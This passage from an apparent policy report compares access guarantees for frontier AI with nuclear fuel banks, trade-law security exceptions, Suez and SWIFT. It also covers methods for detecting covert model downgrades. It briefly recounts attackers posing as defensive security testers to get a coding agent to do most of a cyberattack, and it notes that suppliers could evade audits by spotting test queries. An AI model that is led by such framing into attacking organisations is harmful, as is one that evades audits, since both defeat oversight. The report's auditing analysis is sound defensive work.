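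If its request is approved, the country signs a supply agreement and pays the full current cost of refilling the bank, with no subsidy, before the uranium leaves. In a general shortage it would pay shortage prices, but its payment would restore the stock for the next applicant. The agreement limits the uranium to power-station fuel and forbids the country to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

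The cylinders then go by train to a plant that turns the uranium into fuel. The bank stores uranium hexafluoride, which keeps well and can be made into fuel for any type of reactor. Finished fuel has to match a particular reactor, so the country still needs a manufacturer willing to make it. It also needs a route out of Kazakhstan, which is landlocked. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia for this purpose, but a country in a dispute with Russia might not want to rely on it.

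No country is known to have drawn on the bank.

### The Russian and American reserves

Russia had set up its own reserve by 2010. It holds 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, a third more than the IAEA's bank. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, pays for the stock, and the IAEA applies safeguards to it, according to Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015). The United States announced the American Assured Fuel Supply in 2011. Britain keeps no stock for this purpose but has guaranteed supplies of enrichment services, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

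The main difference is where the uranium is and who owns it. The IAEA's expert group had warned that a reserve made up of suppliers' promises would leave the material in "precisely those countries that are trusted least" by the states seeking assurance. The warning also applies to a stock in Russia or the United States. Ukraine was a member of the Angarsk centre in 2015, seven years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

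The IAEA's bank only partly avoids this problem. An international body owns the uranium, and the country that stores it had no nuclear power station when it agreed to host the bank. But Russia enriched the second shipment, The Times of Central Asia reported. The uranium's origin matters less once it is in storage, though refilling the bank still depends on the same few enrichers.

### Whether the bank does its job

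Supporters make two main claims. The first is that the bank should discourage cutoffs, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer that has a substitute. The second is that a country confident of its fuel has less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also serve a weapons programme. President Barack Obama made the second argument in Prague in 2009, when he said that access to peaceful nuclear power "must be the right of every nation that renounces nuclear weapons" (Exchange Monitor).

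The bank's lack of use does not show whether it deters cutoffs, because it would also have gone unused if no supplier had planned one. The expert group listed four motives for enriching uranium other than weapons: less dependence on foreigners, bad past experience, national prestige, and hopes of a technical advantage. It thought an outside guarantee would address the first two. Iran has continued to insist on enriching uranium at home since the bank was filled, but it is a poor test of the guarantee because its long dispute with the Board over safeguards has kept it from qualifying for the bank's fuel.

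Critics replied that the market already protected customers. The expert group found that one Finnish power station had, in two years, bought uranium mined in seven countries and enriched by three companies. The IAEA's *Assurance of nuclear fuel supply* accepts that the market works well and defends the bank as a source of confidence. That is a reasonable case for insurance, since a government can stop exports even when companies have plenty to sell. But the Finnish example suggests that several independent suppliers protect a customer better than a small reserve does.

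Some user states saw the proposals as a threat to their rights. The expert group expected that a country would probably have to give up its own enrichment in return for guaranteed fuel, and many governments thought this would rewrite Article IV. The final rules dropped this condition, and the IAEA says the bank does not affect any member's right to develop its own fuel cycle. That made the bank acceptable to more countries but gave the suppliers less in return for their money.

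The eligibility rules are harder to defend. A country is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue involving it, even if nobody has found a breach. The main supplier countries sit on the Board and can help put an issue before it. Iran also complained in 1987 that Africa, the Middle East and South Asia had too few seats. The rules do have advantages over a letter from a commerce secretary. They are public, the Board fixed them in advance, and an international official decides each request. Donors were also unlikely to pay for a bank that could supply a suspected weapons programme.

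The bank would have solved none of the disputes that damaged trust. India would have failed the requirement for comprehensive safeguards. Iran had no working power station in 1991. Customers in 1974 wanted fuel for reactors that would start years later, and the whole stock would have supplied only one of those reactors. The bank best suits a small country with one or two reactors, a clean safeguards record and a supplier that cuts it off for unrelated reasons.

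### What a reserve for AI could hold

The most obvious thing to store is a copy of a closed model's weights, which the developer could deposit with a neutral custodian for use only after a cutoff. Running a model does not use up its weights, so one copy could serve every eligible country, whereas 90 tonnes of uranium can serve only one or two. But the home state would probably not let user states have the weights, since nobody could recall the copies. The custodian would therefore have to keep the weights and run the model itself.

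The custodian would need chips and electricity. The expert group counted the cost of idle capacity as a drawback of guaranteed enrichment, and idle chips would also lose value as better ones came out. The custodian could rent out its chips in normal times and reclaim them in an emergency. It could not afford enough for everyone, so it would still need to decide in advance which users came first.

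Safeguards would be more intrusive for AI than for nuclear fuel. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium and compare the amounts with a country's accounts. To check for misuse of a model, the custodian would have to examine what people asked it, which could include patients' records or a ministry's plans. User states might prefer a model that is too weak to need such checks.

A promise that countries can keep using older models might therefore be the easiest to obtain. The June order did not touch Anthropic's older models, so the United States could have made that promise and still issued the order. A hospital that had built its software on an older model could have kept using it. The promise would do less for a bank defending itself against attackers who use the newest model.

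A reserve could not hold a model that its developer had not yet deposited, or the corrections that developers make after release. It would also need to be running before a cutoff, because a model generates each reply on request. The IAEA's procedure involves an application, a ruling, a contract, payment and delivery by rail. Tarapur could have waited for these steps, but a hospital using a remote model would need a replacement within hours.

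## Security exceptions and who decides when they apply

A country that wants uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank has to persuade an international official that it qualifies. Most trade treaties instead let a government that stops a supply rely on a security exception, which excuses a breach made to protect a state's essential security interests. If that government alone decides when the exception applies, its promise of access is worth little in a crisis. A tribunal's power to check the claim strengthens the promise, but how much depends on what the tribunal may examine and whether the losing state has to obey.

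### "Necessary" and "considers necessary"

In 1985 the United States imposed a trade embargo on Nicaragua. Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice that the embargo broke a 1956 friendship treaty, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The court held in 1986 that it could judge necessity for itself, and it found no evidence that the embargo was necessary to protect those interests.

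The judges contrasted that wording with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on trade in goods that the WTO now administers. Article XXI(b) protects any "action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", where "it" is the state taking the action. Lawyers call such wording self-judging. But the clause then lists three kinds of action: those relating to nuclear materials, those relating to arms and to goods that supply a military establishment, and those "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The text does not make clear whether the state also decides for itself that its action falls into one of these categories.

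The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which would govern most sales of AI abroad, has almost the same clause in Article XIV bis. It repeats "it considers necessary" and the words about war and emergency, and its military exception covers services supplied for "provisioning a military establishment". Unlike the GATT clause, it also requires states to inform the WTO's services council of such measures as fully as possible and to tell it when they end.

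Some newer treaties omit the list of situations in which a security exception applies. The trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic protects whatever a state considers necessary for its essential security. The US agreement with Colombia adds a footnote stating that tribunals "shall find that the exception applies" once a state invokes it. Even so, the arbitrators in *Seda v Colombia* reviewed whether Colombia had invoked the clause in good faith, according to *Essential Security Interests Exceptions and the Limits of Self-Judgment*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!

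### The test in *Traffic in Transit*

No WTO panel had interpreted Article XXI until Ukraine brought a case against Russia over transit. From 1 January 2016, Ukraine could not send goods bound for Kazakhstan by road or rail across its border with Russia and had to route them through Belarus, according to the WTO panel's report, *Russia* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia had broken the GATT's guarantee of freedom of transit, a rule much like the postal union's. Russia did not defend its restrictions under that rule. It asked the panel only to record that it had invoked Article XXI.

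The panel refused because it regarded the existence of a war or emergency as an objective fact it could determine. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Ordinary political or economic differences did not qualify. The panel then checked that Russia had acted during the emergency.

Russia also had to identify its security interests clearly enough to show that they were genuine. The panel took "essential" interests to mean those tied to a state's basic functions, such as protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. A state can largely choose which of these it is protecting, but it must act in good faith and cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. The panel then asked whether the restrictions were too remote from the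 emergency to be plausibly seen as protecting those interests. Once they passed that check, Russia alone decided whether they were necessary.

The panel ruled for Russia, citing the UN General Assembly's recognition of an armed conflict by the end of 2016 and the sanctions that several countries had imposed on Russia over Ukraine. It added that Ukraine would have established a breach in normal times. Neither side appealed. The guarantee of transit therefore failed in the kind of crisis in which Ukraine needed it.

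Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, object that panels now focus on when a state may act and much less on what it may do. Under this approach, panels could uphold a ban far broader than the danger requires if it coincided with a real emergency.

### Later rulings, to 2026

Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in June 2017. A pirate broadcaster then began showing the sports channels of beIN, a Qatari company, to Saudi viewers. Saudi measures prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, and the authorities did not prosecute the pirates. In June 2020 a panel applied the *Traffic in Transit* test under the matching security exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It accepted the obstacles to hiring lawyers as part of a general policy of ending contact with Qataris, but found no plausible link between Saudi security and the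 failure to prosecute the pirates. The plausibility check is weak, but it can separate a security measure from an unrelated one adopted during the same quarrel.

Panels applied the emergency requirement more strictly against the United States. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security and worldwide overcapacity. In December 2022, panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye found that the situation the United States cited was not an emergency in international relations. Later that month another panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong must carry a "China" label. It accepted that the United States had serious concerns about China's treatment of Hong Kong, but held that an emergency required something close to a breakdown in relations, which had not happened because the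 two sides were still trading and cooperating.

In 2023 another WTO panel had to decide whether Türkiye could treat the US duties as "safeguards", temporary protection against a surge of imports, and retaliate on that basis. The panel needed to know only that the United States had acted under Article XXI, and did not have to decide whether the American claim met the article's conditions. Its acceptance of the duties as security measures therefore conflicts less with the steel ruling than Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global* (2023) suggested in reporting that the panel had contradicted that ruling.

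An important recent decision on self-judging clauses came from investment arbitration. In 2018, during nationwide unrest in Nicaragua, armed groups occupied an avocado plantation owned by an American company, Riverside Coffee. The government negotiated with the occupiers instead of using force, and the last of them left in August 2021, after the business had been destroyed. Nicaragua argued that the treaty's security exception put its conduct beyond review. In October 2025 the tribunal examined whether Nicaragua had invoked the clause in time to warn its treaty partners and their investors, and whether its measures had a plausible link to its security. It applied the exception only until the end of July 2018, when the unrest subsided, although it accepted that the country remained tense. Riverside still lost because the tribunal found that Nicaragua had taken reasonable care.

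Other tribunals may not follow this reasoning because, as EJIL: Talk! points out, the treaty contains no duty to give notice. If they did, a home state could not rely on a security exception long after the danger had passed, or raise it for the first time in litigation.

Two WTO panels ruled in 2026 on exceptions other than security. In January, one rejected the American argument that a bonus tax credit for projects using US-made steel and components protected public morals. According to *Into the Void* (Naidu 2026), the panel found in the legislative record that ministers and senators had defended the credit on economic grounds. The United States had invoked the security exception, Article XXI, only for a separate rule about electric cars, and China dropped its challenge to that rule after Congress ended the car credit. In July, the other panel rejected Türkiye's environmental defence of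 extra duties on Chinese electric cars, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries.

According to an article published by WITA, a Washington trade association, a measure designed with a clear security purpose is more likely to survive than an economic measure given a security label later. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a stated security purpose from the start.

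### The American position and the missing appeal body

The United States has never accepted that panels can review these decisions. In March 2026 it proposed that WTO members adopt a binding interpretation of the exceptions for goods, services and intellectual property. Under this proposal, each state would judge whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed situations existed, and a panel could only note that the state had invoked the exception. The United States calls litigation on essential security "futile" because no ruling would change a government's view of what its security requires, according to the text reproduced in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026).

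The interpretation would need the votes of only three-quarters of the members. Naidu urges developing countries to oppose it, because only powerful states could sustain a security argument against their trading partners. The interpretation would leave user states unable to enforce a WTO promise of access whenever the home state cited security.

American conduct has so far supported the prediction that litigation is futile. A panel's ruling binds the parties only after the WTO's members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments to it. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023, and neither has taken effect. Saudi Arabia also appealed, and Qatar ended that case after the two countries restored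 relations.

By Naidu's count, governments have stalled more than thirty rulings in this way, and developing countries made over half of the appeals. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States declined, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals between themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

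The Biden administration had suggested a different remedy in December 2024. A state harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim, arguing that it had lost a benefit it was entitled to expect, even if nobody had broken a rule. It could then seek trade concessions to restore the balance without a panel reviewing the security decision. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog asks whether the Trump administration still supports that idea, since the security section of its 2026 proposal does not mention it.

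### Suez, a promise without an exception

Negotiators can also leave out a security exception. Nine powers signed the Convention of Constantinople in October 1888, promising that the Suez Canal would be open "in time of war as in time of peace" to every merchant ship and warship, "without distinction of flag". The Ottoman sultan and his viceroy could take measures to defend Egypt, but Article XI forbade those measures from interfering with free use of the canal.

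Britain, which had occupied Egypt in 1882, signed on condition that the treaty did not restrict its freedom of action during the occupation, and it dropped most of that reservation only in 1904. It generally kept the canal open during other countries' wars. Spanish warships passed through in 1898 to fight the United States in the Philippines, though the authorities in Egypt refused them coal and they soon turned back. Russian warships used the canal in 1904 on their way to fight Japan, Britain's ally. In 1935 Italian troopships sailed through to Ethiopia while the League of Nations prepared sanctions against Italy.

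When Britain itself went to war in 1914, German merchant ships took shelter in the canal's ports. The authorities eventually made them leave, and British warships captured them outside territorial waters. British prize courts, which ruled on captured ships, held that the convention protected ships passing through the canal but not ships staying in its ports. The Royal Navy controlled the approaches to the canal for the rest of that war and again in the Second World War, so enemy ships could not use their right of passage.

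Egypt barred Israeli ships after the war of 1948 and confiscated goods bound for Israel from other countries' ships. It continued after the two countries signed an armistice in February 1949, arguing that an armistice was not peace and that it still had the right to defend itself. On 1 September 1951 the UN Security Council rejected this argument by eight votes to none, with three abstentions. It reasoned that after two and a half years of armistice neither side could claim to be actively at war, and it called on Egypt to end the restrictions.

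Egypt did not comply. In March 1954 the Soviet Union vetoed another resolution on the subject, and that September Egypt seized an Israeli freighter, the *Bat Galim*, at the southern entrance. Israeli ships began to use the canal only in 1979, after the two countries made peace.

Egypt based its exception on the general right of self-defence, not on the convention. A home state could do the same under an AI treaty that had no security clause. The absence of a clause helped Israel win the legal argument in 1951, but Egypt still controlled the canal's ports and customs and could stop ships there. The company that operated the canal until 1956 was largely French- and British-owned, but that did not keep the canal open to Israel either.

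### SWIFT, an operator owned by its users

Most international payments depend on SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative near Brussels that presents itself as neutral and carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT does not hold anyone's money, but a bank without access to it has to send instructions by slower, less secure routes, and many foreign banks stop dealing with that bank.

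In early 2012, US senators were preparing sanctions that could have applied to SWIFT's directors if it kept serving Iranian banks. On 15 March, the EU banned such services to the Iranian banks on its own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them two days later. Its chief executive called the disconnection extraordinary and unprecedented. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect.

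In 2018 the United States left that agreement and restored its sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement and had forbidden European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT nonetheless suspended some Iranian banks in November, citing the stability of the financial system. Many of its member banks depended on access to the dollar, so the United States could put pressure on SWIFT even though it was a Belgian cooperative subject to EU law.

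After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks from 12 March. It left out Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled many of Europe's payments for Russian energy, and did not add Sberbank until June. Europe's dependence on Russian energy protected those two banks better than SWIFT's neutrality did. Russia had begun building its own messaging system in 2014, after an earlier threat of disconnection.

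Banks on the EU's sanctions list could ask a court to examine the evidence against them, which Anthropic's foreign customers could not do. Iran's Bank Mellat persuaded the EU's General Court in January 2013 that the case against it was too weak. The EU governments appealed, which kept the bank on the list. The higher court dismissed their appeal in February 2016, after the nuclear agreement had already lifted the sanctions on the bank.

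### The June 2026 letter under American law

The Commerce Department can tell a company in an unpublished letter, which exporters call an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic extended the method from named customers to all foreigners worldwide. It was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

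The letter relied on two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

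Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it sees no precedent for using that ground to require a licence for all foreigners regardless of country or purpose. The letter also did not identify what made the models controlled "technology". The statute defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. A January 2025 Biden administration rule, which the next administration declined to enforce, had covered only model weights.

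On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires before designating an emerging technology. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities and who could decide to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

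Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" for is-informed letters. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, assesses models. His answer fits the military intelligence regulation, which allows such letters, better than the section on emerging technologies.

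Courts offer limited help. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff usually has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, which left little for the court to vacate. He attributed the decision to a new risk evaluation by the same bureau that had administered the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

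The executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the letter ten days later and the administration's other steps, including its control over the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, amount to licensing in practice. Kessler gave this argument some support by telling the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to set conditions on such restrictions, including mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law could protect foreign users indirectly, because American customers like Legion would have their own reasons to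 enforce it.

### The June 2026 letter under trade law

If the European Union had taken the letter to the WTO, it would first have had to show that the United States had promised anything about the service. A country that buys chips can at least point to a rule, because the GATT generally prohibits restrictions on exports of goods and binds every member without requiring it to list particular products. China relied on that treaty when it complained about American chip controls in December 2022. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, writes that neither WTO case law nor scholars have thoroughly explored whether those controls are legal.

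Remote access to a model sends no goods across a border, and the GATS, which governs trade in services, has no general ban on export restrictions. Its duties on market access and national treatment apply only to the sectors each state has listed. The United States has listed computer services, but that commitment protects foreign firms selling to Americans. The duty of most-favoured-nation treatment applies more widely, but it also protects foreign services and their suppliers. A hospital in Lyon that subscribes to Claude is a customer, so none of these duties clearly covers it. Critics of the Telmex ruling were troubled by the same lack of clear protection for customers.

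A French company that sells American law firms an assistant built on Claude would have a better claim. It is a foreign supplier in a listed sector, and the GATS covers measures affecting "the purchase, payment or use of a service". Washington might breach national treatment if it denied the company a model that its American competitors could use. The argument would be novel, and would protect France's exporters rather than its hospitals.

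The company would then have to prove discrimination. This was difficult for the first two weeks, because its American competitors had also lost the models. The claim became stronger on 26 June, when listed American organisations regained Mythos 5 and French ones did not. Most-favoured-nation treatment would not help, because the letter applied to every foreign country.

If the claim got that far, the United States would invoke Article XIV bis. The article's military heading fits the stated fear that foreign intelligence services would use the models, but it covers services supplied for a military purpose, and a legal assistant isn't sold for that purpose. The United States has a better chance under the emergency heading, where it could cite Russia's war in Ukraine, since the letter named Russia, and its own strikes on Iran that February. Tension with China alone might not be enough after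 the Hong Kong ruling.

If the panel accepted that there was an emergency, the United States would probably win on the remaining issues. A rule covering French users is broad, but a spy could use a French account, and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were. The lack of interagency review, and Anthropic's claim that a Chinese open-weight model could do the same things, would support an argument that the order was unnecessary, but the *Traffic in Transit* test leaves that judgement to the state. The complaint would therefore depend mainly on whether there was an emergency, and it is uncertain how the panel would rule on that.

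Even a successful WTO complaint would have come too late. WTO rules normally require sixty days of consultations before a state can ask for a panel, or twenty in urgent cases, and the controls lasted eighteen days. A successful complainant can ask for the measure to end, but WTO rulings do not ordinarily compensate for past losses. If the United States had kept the order, it could have appealed and kept the ruling from becoming binding. Even with a binding ruling, the final sanction is retaliation, and Naidu observes that countries with small markets cannot inflict enough loss to change a large state's policy. The Biden administration's alternative, a non-violation claim, would not help either, because under the GATS such a claim needs a specific commitment, and the United States has made none to keep its companies serving customers abroad.

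Investment tribunals can award money for past losses, but they have disagreed about security defences. Citing national security, the Indian government told a state company, Antrix, to cancel a contract leasing satellite spectrum to the firm Devas. According to the law firm White & Case's guide *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, the tribunal in a claim by Deutsche Telekom rejected the defence. The tribunal in the *Devas* case attributed 60 per cent of the decision to essential security and reduced the damages accordingly. Neither ruling would help the hospital in Lyon, because investment treaties protect investors in the country that acts against them, and the hospital has only bought a service from that country.

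## Whether the conditions that made these regimes work hold for AI

Existing trade and investment law would give a hospital in Lyon almost no protection against another order like the June letter, so an access guarantee would need a new treaty. The main reason to think one could work is that earlier treaties did. Written out, this argument from precedent has four premises:

1. Countries need frontier AI and cannot replace it.
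2. A few suppliers control it.
3. Treaties secured access to comparable services.
4. The conditions that made those treaties work hold for AI.

If all four are true, a treaty could probably secure access to frontier AI as well.

### Concentrated supply and a mixed record

The claim that a few suppliers control frontier AI is the easiest to defend. Since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of building a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a country that starts later has to spend more to catch up.

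Past treaties protected users well against commercial refusals but rarely against a government that had decided to stop the service. The telegraph and postal unions kept messages moving in peacetime, and the wireless conventions opened a company's closed network. But Britain could still suspend coded telegrams during the South African War, and the United States could still stop supplying uranium to India.

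### Five conditions

The regimes that worked shared some features. Each side supplied something the other needed, as when Belgium and Switzerland delivered each other's letters. The home state gained from leaving the service open. The carrier could ignore what its customers sent, and serving one more customer cost it little. When one side broke the rules, the other could see it.

| Regime | Each side supplies something the other needs | Home state gains from openness | Carrier can ignore content | One more user costs little | A breach is easy to see |
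|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US common carriers | Partly: customers brought only money | Yes: the customers were its own voters | Yes: a wire carried any words | Yes, until the wagon or wire was full | Partly: rates were public, costs were not |
| Telegraph union | Yes: each needed the other's wires | Yes in peace, no in war | Mostly: offices could stop dangerous messages | Yes, until the wire was busy | Yes: states had to announce suspensions |
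| Wireless conventions | Yes: ships needed foreign coast stations | Yes: Britain's merchant fleet gained | Yes: the quarrel was about equipment | Yes, apart from interference | Yes: the operator refused to answer |
| Postal union | Yes: each delivered the other's letters | Yes: its own citizens' letters arrived | Mostly: packages came to need customs data | Yes for letters, less so for packages | Yes: the mail stopped |
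| Panama Canal | Partly: Britain could help Wilson elsewhere | Mostly: foreign ships paid tolls | Yes in peacetime | Yes, while the locks had room | Yes: Congress published the exemption |
| Phone calls to Mexico | Yes: each country completed the other's calls | Partly: high charges also earned money | Yes: a call's content made no difference | Yes, outside busy periods | Partly: Mexico did not submit cost figures |
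| Intelsat before 2001 | Yes: a call needed ground stations at both ends | Yes, until American rivals appeared | Yes: satellites relayed any signal | Yes: another ground station cost almost nothing | Yes: members set the charges themselves |
| GPS | No: foreign users supply nothing | Mostly: civilians benefit, but so can enemies | Yes: it carries no messages | Yes: the satellites broadcast to everyone | Yes: receivers reveal the error |
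| Nuclear fuel | Partly: customers accepted inspections | Partly: customers' dependence gave it influence | No: suppliers feared weapons programmes | No: each reactor uses scarce enrichment | Yes: the shipment does not arrive |
| Frontier AI | Mostly no: few countries supply more than revenue | Partly: sales earn money, control gives influence | No: suppliers must screen for misuse | No: every reply uses scarce chips | Partly: a shutdown is obvious, a weaker model is not |

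These scores are judgements, and conditions drawn from nine cases will naturally fit those cases. Better evidence comes from regimes in which one condition changed while the treaty stayed in force. The postal union was 144 years old when the United States threatened to leave in a dispute over packages, which cost much more to deliver than letters. Intelsat's members sold their network after cables had given the United States other ways to reach them.

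No single condition is essential. Foreign users of GPS give the United States nothing in return, yet it has kept the signal open, partly because an additional receiver costs it nothing. AI lacks that advantage too. Its scores are closest to those of nuclear fuel, where customers have faced both a halt to new orders and a broken supply agreement.

A few user states do have something to trade. Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors made it indispensable to chip buyers, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) advises other countries to look for a similar position in the supply chain. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, suggests creating the mutual need by contract. A country would offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres on its soil in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company that broke the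 promise would lose power to its data centre, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break it. This could work for Norway or the Gulf states, but a country with expensive electricity cannot make this offer.

The home state's interest is also less clear than it was for letters. Leicht expects an American administration to eventually use its control over models to win concessions in unrelated disputes. The June order is weak evidence for that, since Washington lifted it without asking foreign governments for anything.

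### Screening, scarce capacity and short-lived models

Postal clerks could deliver a letter without reading it, but an AI developer has to look at what its customers ask, and even that may not be enough to detect misuse. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive security testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A bank checking its own network might send much the same requests, so the developer has to judge the customer as well as the request.

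Suppliers also watch for distillation, the training of a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. The telegraph had no equivalent, because nobody could build a rival network by sending telegrams. Leicht expects developers to respond with stricter identity checks and access conditions that depend on geopolitics. A treaty could hardly forbid such checks, and they give suppliers a defensible reason to turn away foreign customers.

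Capacity is the next difficulty, since every reply from a model uses scarce chips. Leicht reports that Anthropic was so short of them that it sought space in its rival xAI's data centres. He doubts that efficiency gains will solve this, because they make last year's abilities cheap while the newest ones grow more expensive. But Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. That will relieve the shortage only if demand grows more slowly. If it does not, Leicht thinks American firms could get priority access to American models, much as some in Washington have proposed giving them first refusal on American chips.

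Models also go out of date within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores releases from different years on one scale. Claude Fable 5 scored 323 in June, Fable 5.1 reached 337 at the start of September, and Fable 5.2 led with 368 by 3 December. A treaty signed in June that guaranteed access to Fable 5 would, by December, cover a model 45 points behind the leader. A treaty that guaranteed access to whichever model was newest would keep its value, but the newest models are the ones governments most want to hold back.

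### Detecting a weaker model from outside

A supplier can lower the quality of a service without stopping it. It can tighten rate limits, send some requests to a smaller model, store the model's weights less precisely to save computing power, or change the hidden instructions that accompany each request. Customers notice rate limits because their requests fail, but they may miss the other changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them, although they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model at the peak. A deliberate reduction in quality for one country could be just as hard to spot.

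Chauvin and colleagues devised a test that needs only the model's replies. A model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each candidate. At the lowest randomness setting, it picks the most likely candidate, so the same input normally produces the same first token. For some inputs, however, two candidates are almost exactly tied, so the first token varies. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

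The tester sends many random inputs three times each and keeps the inputs whose answers varied. It then records how often each answer comes up, and repeats the measurement later. Suppose an unchanged model answers one of these inputs with "the" half the time and "a" the other half. Ten queries would all return the same answer only once in 512 attempts, so if ten queries today all return "the", the model has very probably changed.

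In trials on 131 commercial services covering 78 models, the team found suitable inputs for most of them, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier tests that also use only the models' replies.

A user state could run the test every day. It could also run the test at the same hour from accounts in Lyon and Boston to check whether foreigners were getting the same model as Americans. Chauvin and colleagues compared dates rather than places, so nobody knows how well this would work. Different hardware in different data centres can also change the answers, and an inspector would have to rule that out before accusing anyone.

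The test can detect a change in the service but cannot distinguish a downgrade from an improvement or a safety update. It also cannot detect that the service was already poor when measurements began. If the supplier sends only a tenth of requests to a weaker model, nine in ten test replies will still look normal. A safety filter that blocks questions about biology would not show up in replies to random inputs, so the inspector would also need to score the model regularly on real tasks.

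A supplier could also cheat by recognising unusual test queries and sending those to the real model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. Random inputs look nothing like a hospital's questions and would be easy to pick out.

Other methods check whether the model is the one advertised. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test in which the inspector sends ordinary questions and uses its own copy of the advertised model to measure how unlikely each reply is. Honest suppliers use different settings, which can make all the replies seem more or less likely, so the test corrects for this before counting the replies that remain very unlikely. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total gave at least a 69 per cent chance of catching a supplier that replaced a tenth of its replies.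 The test wrongly flagged honest suppliers less than 7 per cent of the time.

The test did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform under ordinary settings. It never caught a 10 per cent substitution and caught a 25 per cent one only 7 per cent of the time. This result matters most for a treaty, because an older version would be the easiest substitute for a developer that wanted to save capacity on foreign customers. The inspector also needs the model's weights, so the test could be run on Claude or GPT only with the developer's help.

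An open-weight model can still change when it runs on someone else's computers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services over more than four months, which detected 37 likely changes. Of those, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the published weights stay the same. To be sure the model it uses does not change, a country has to run its own copy.

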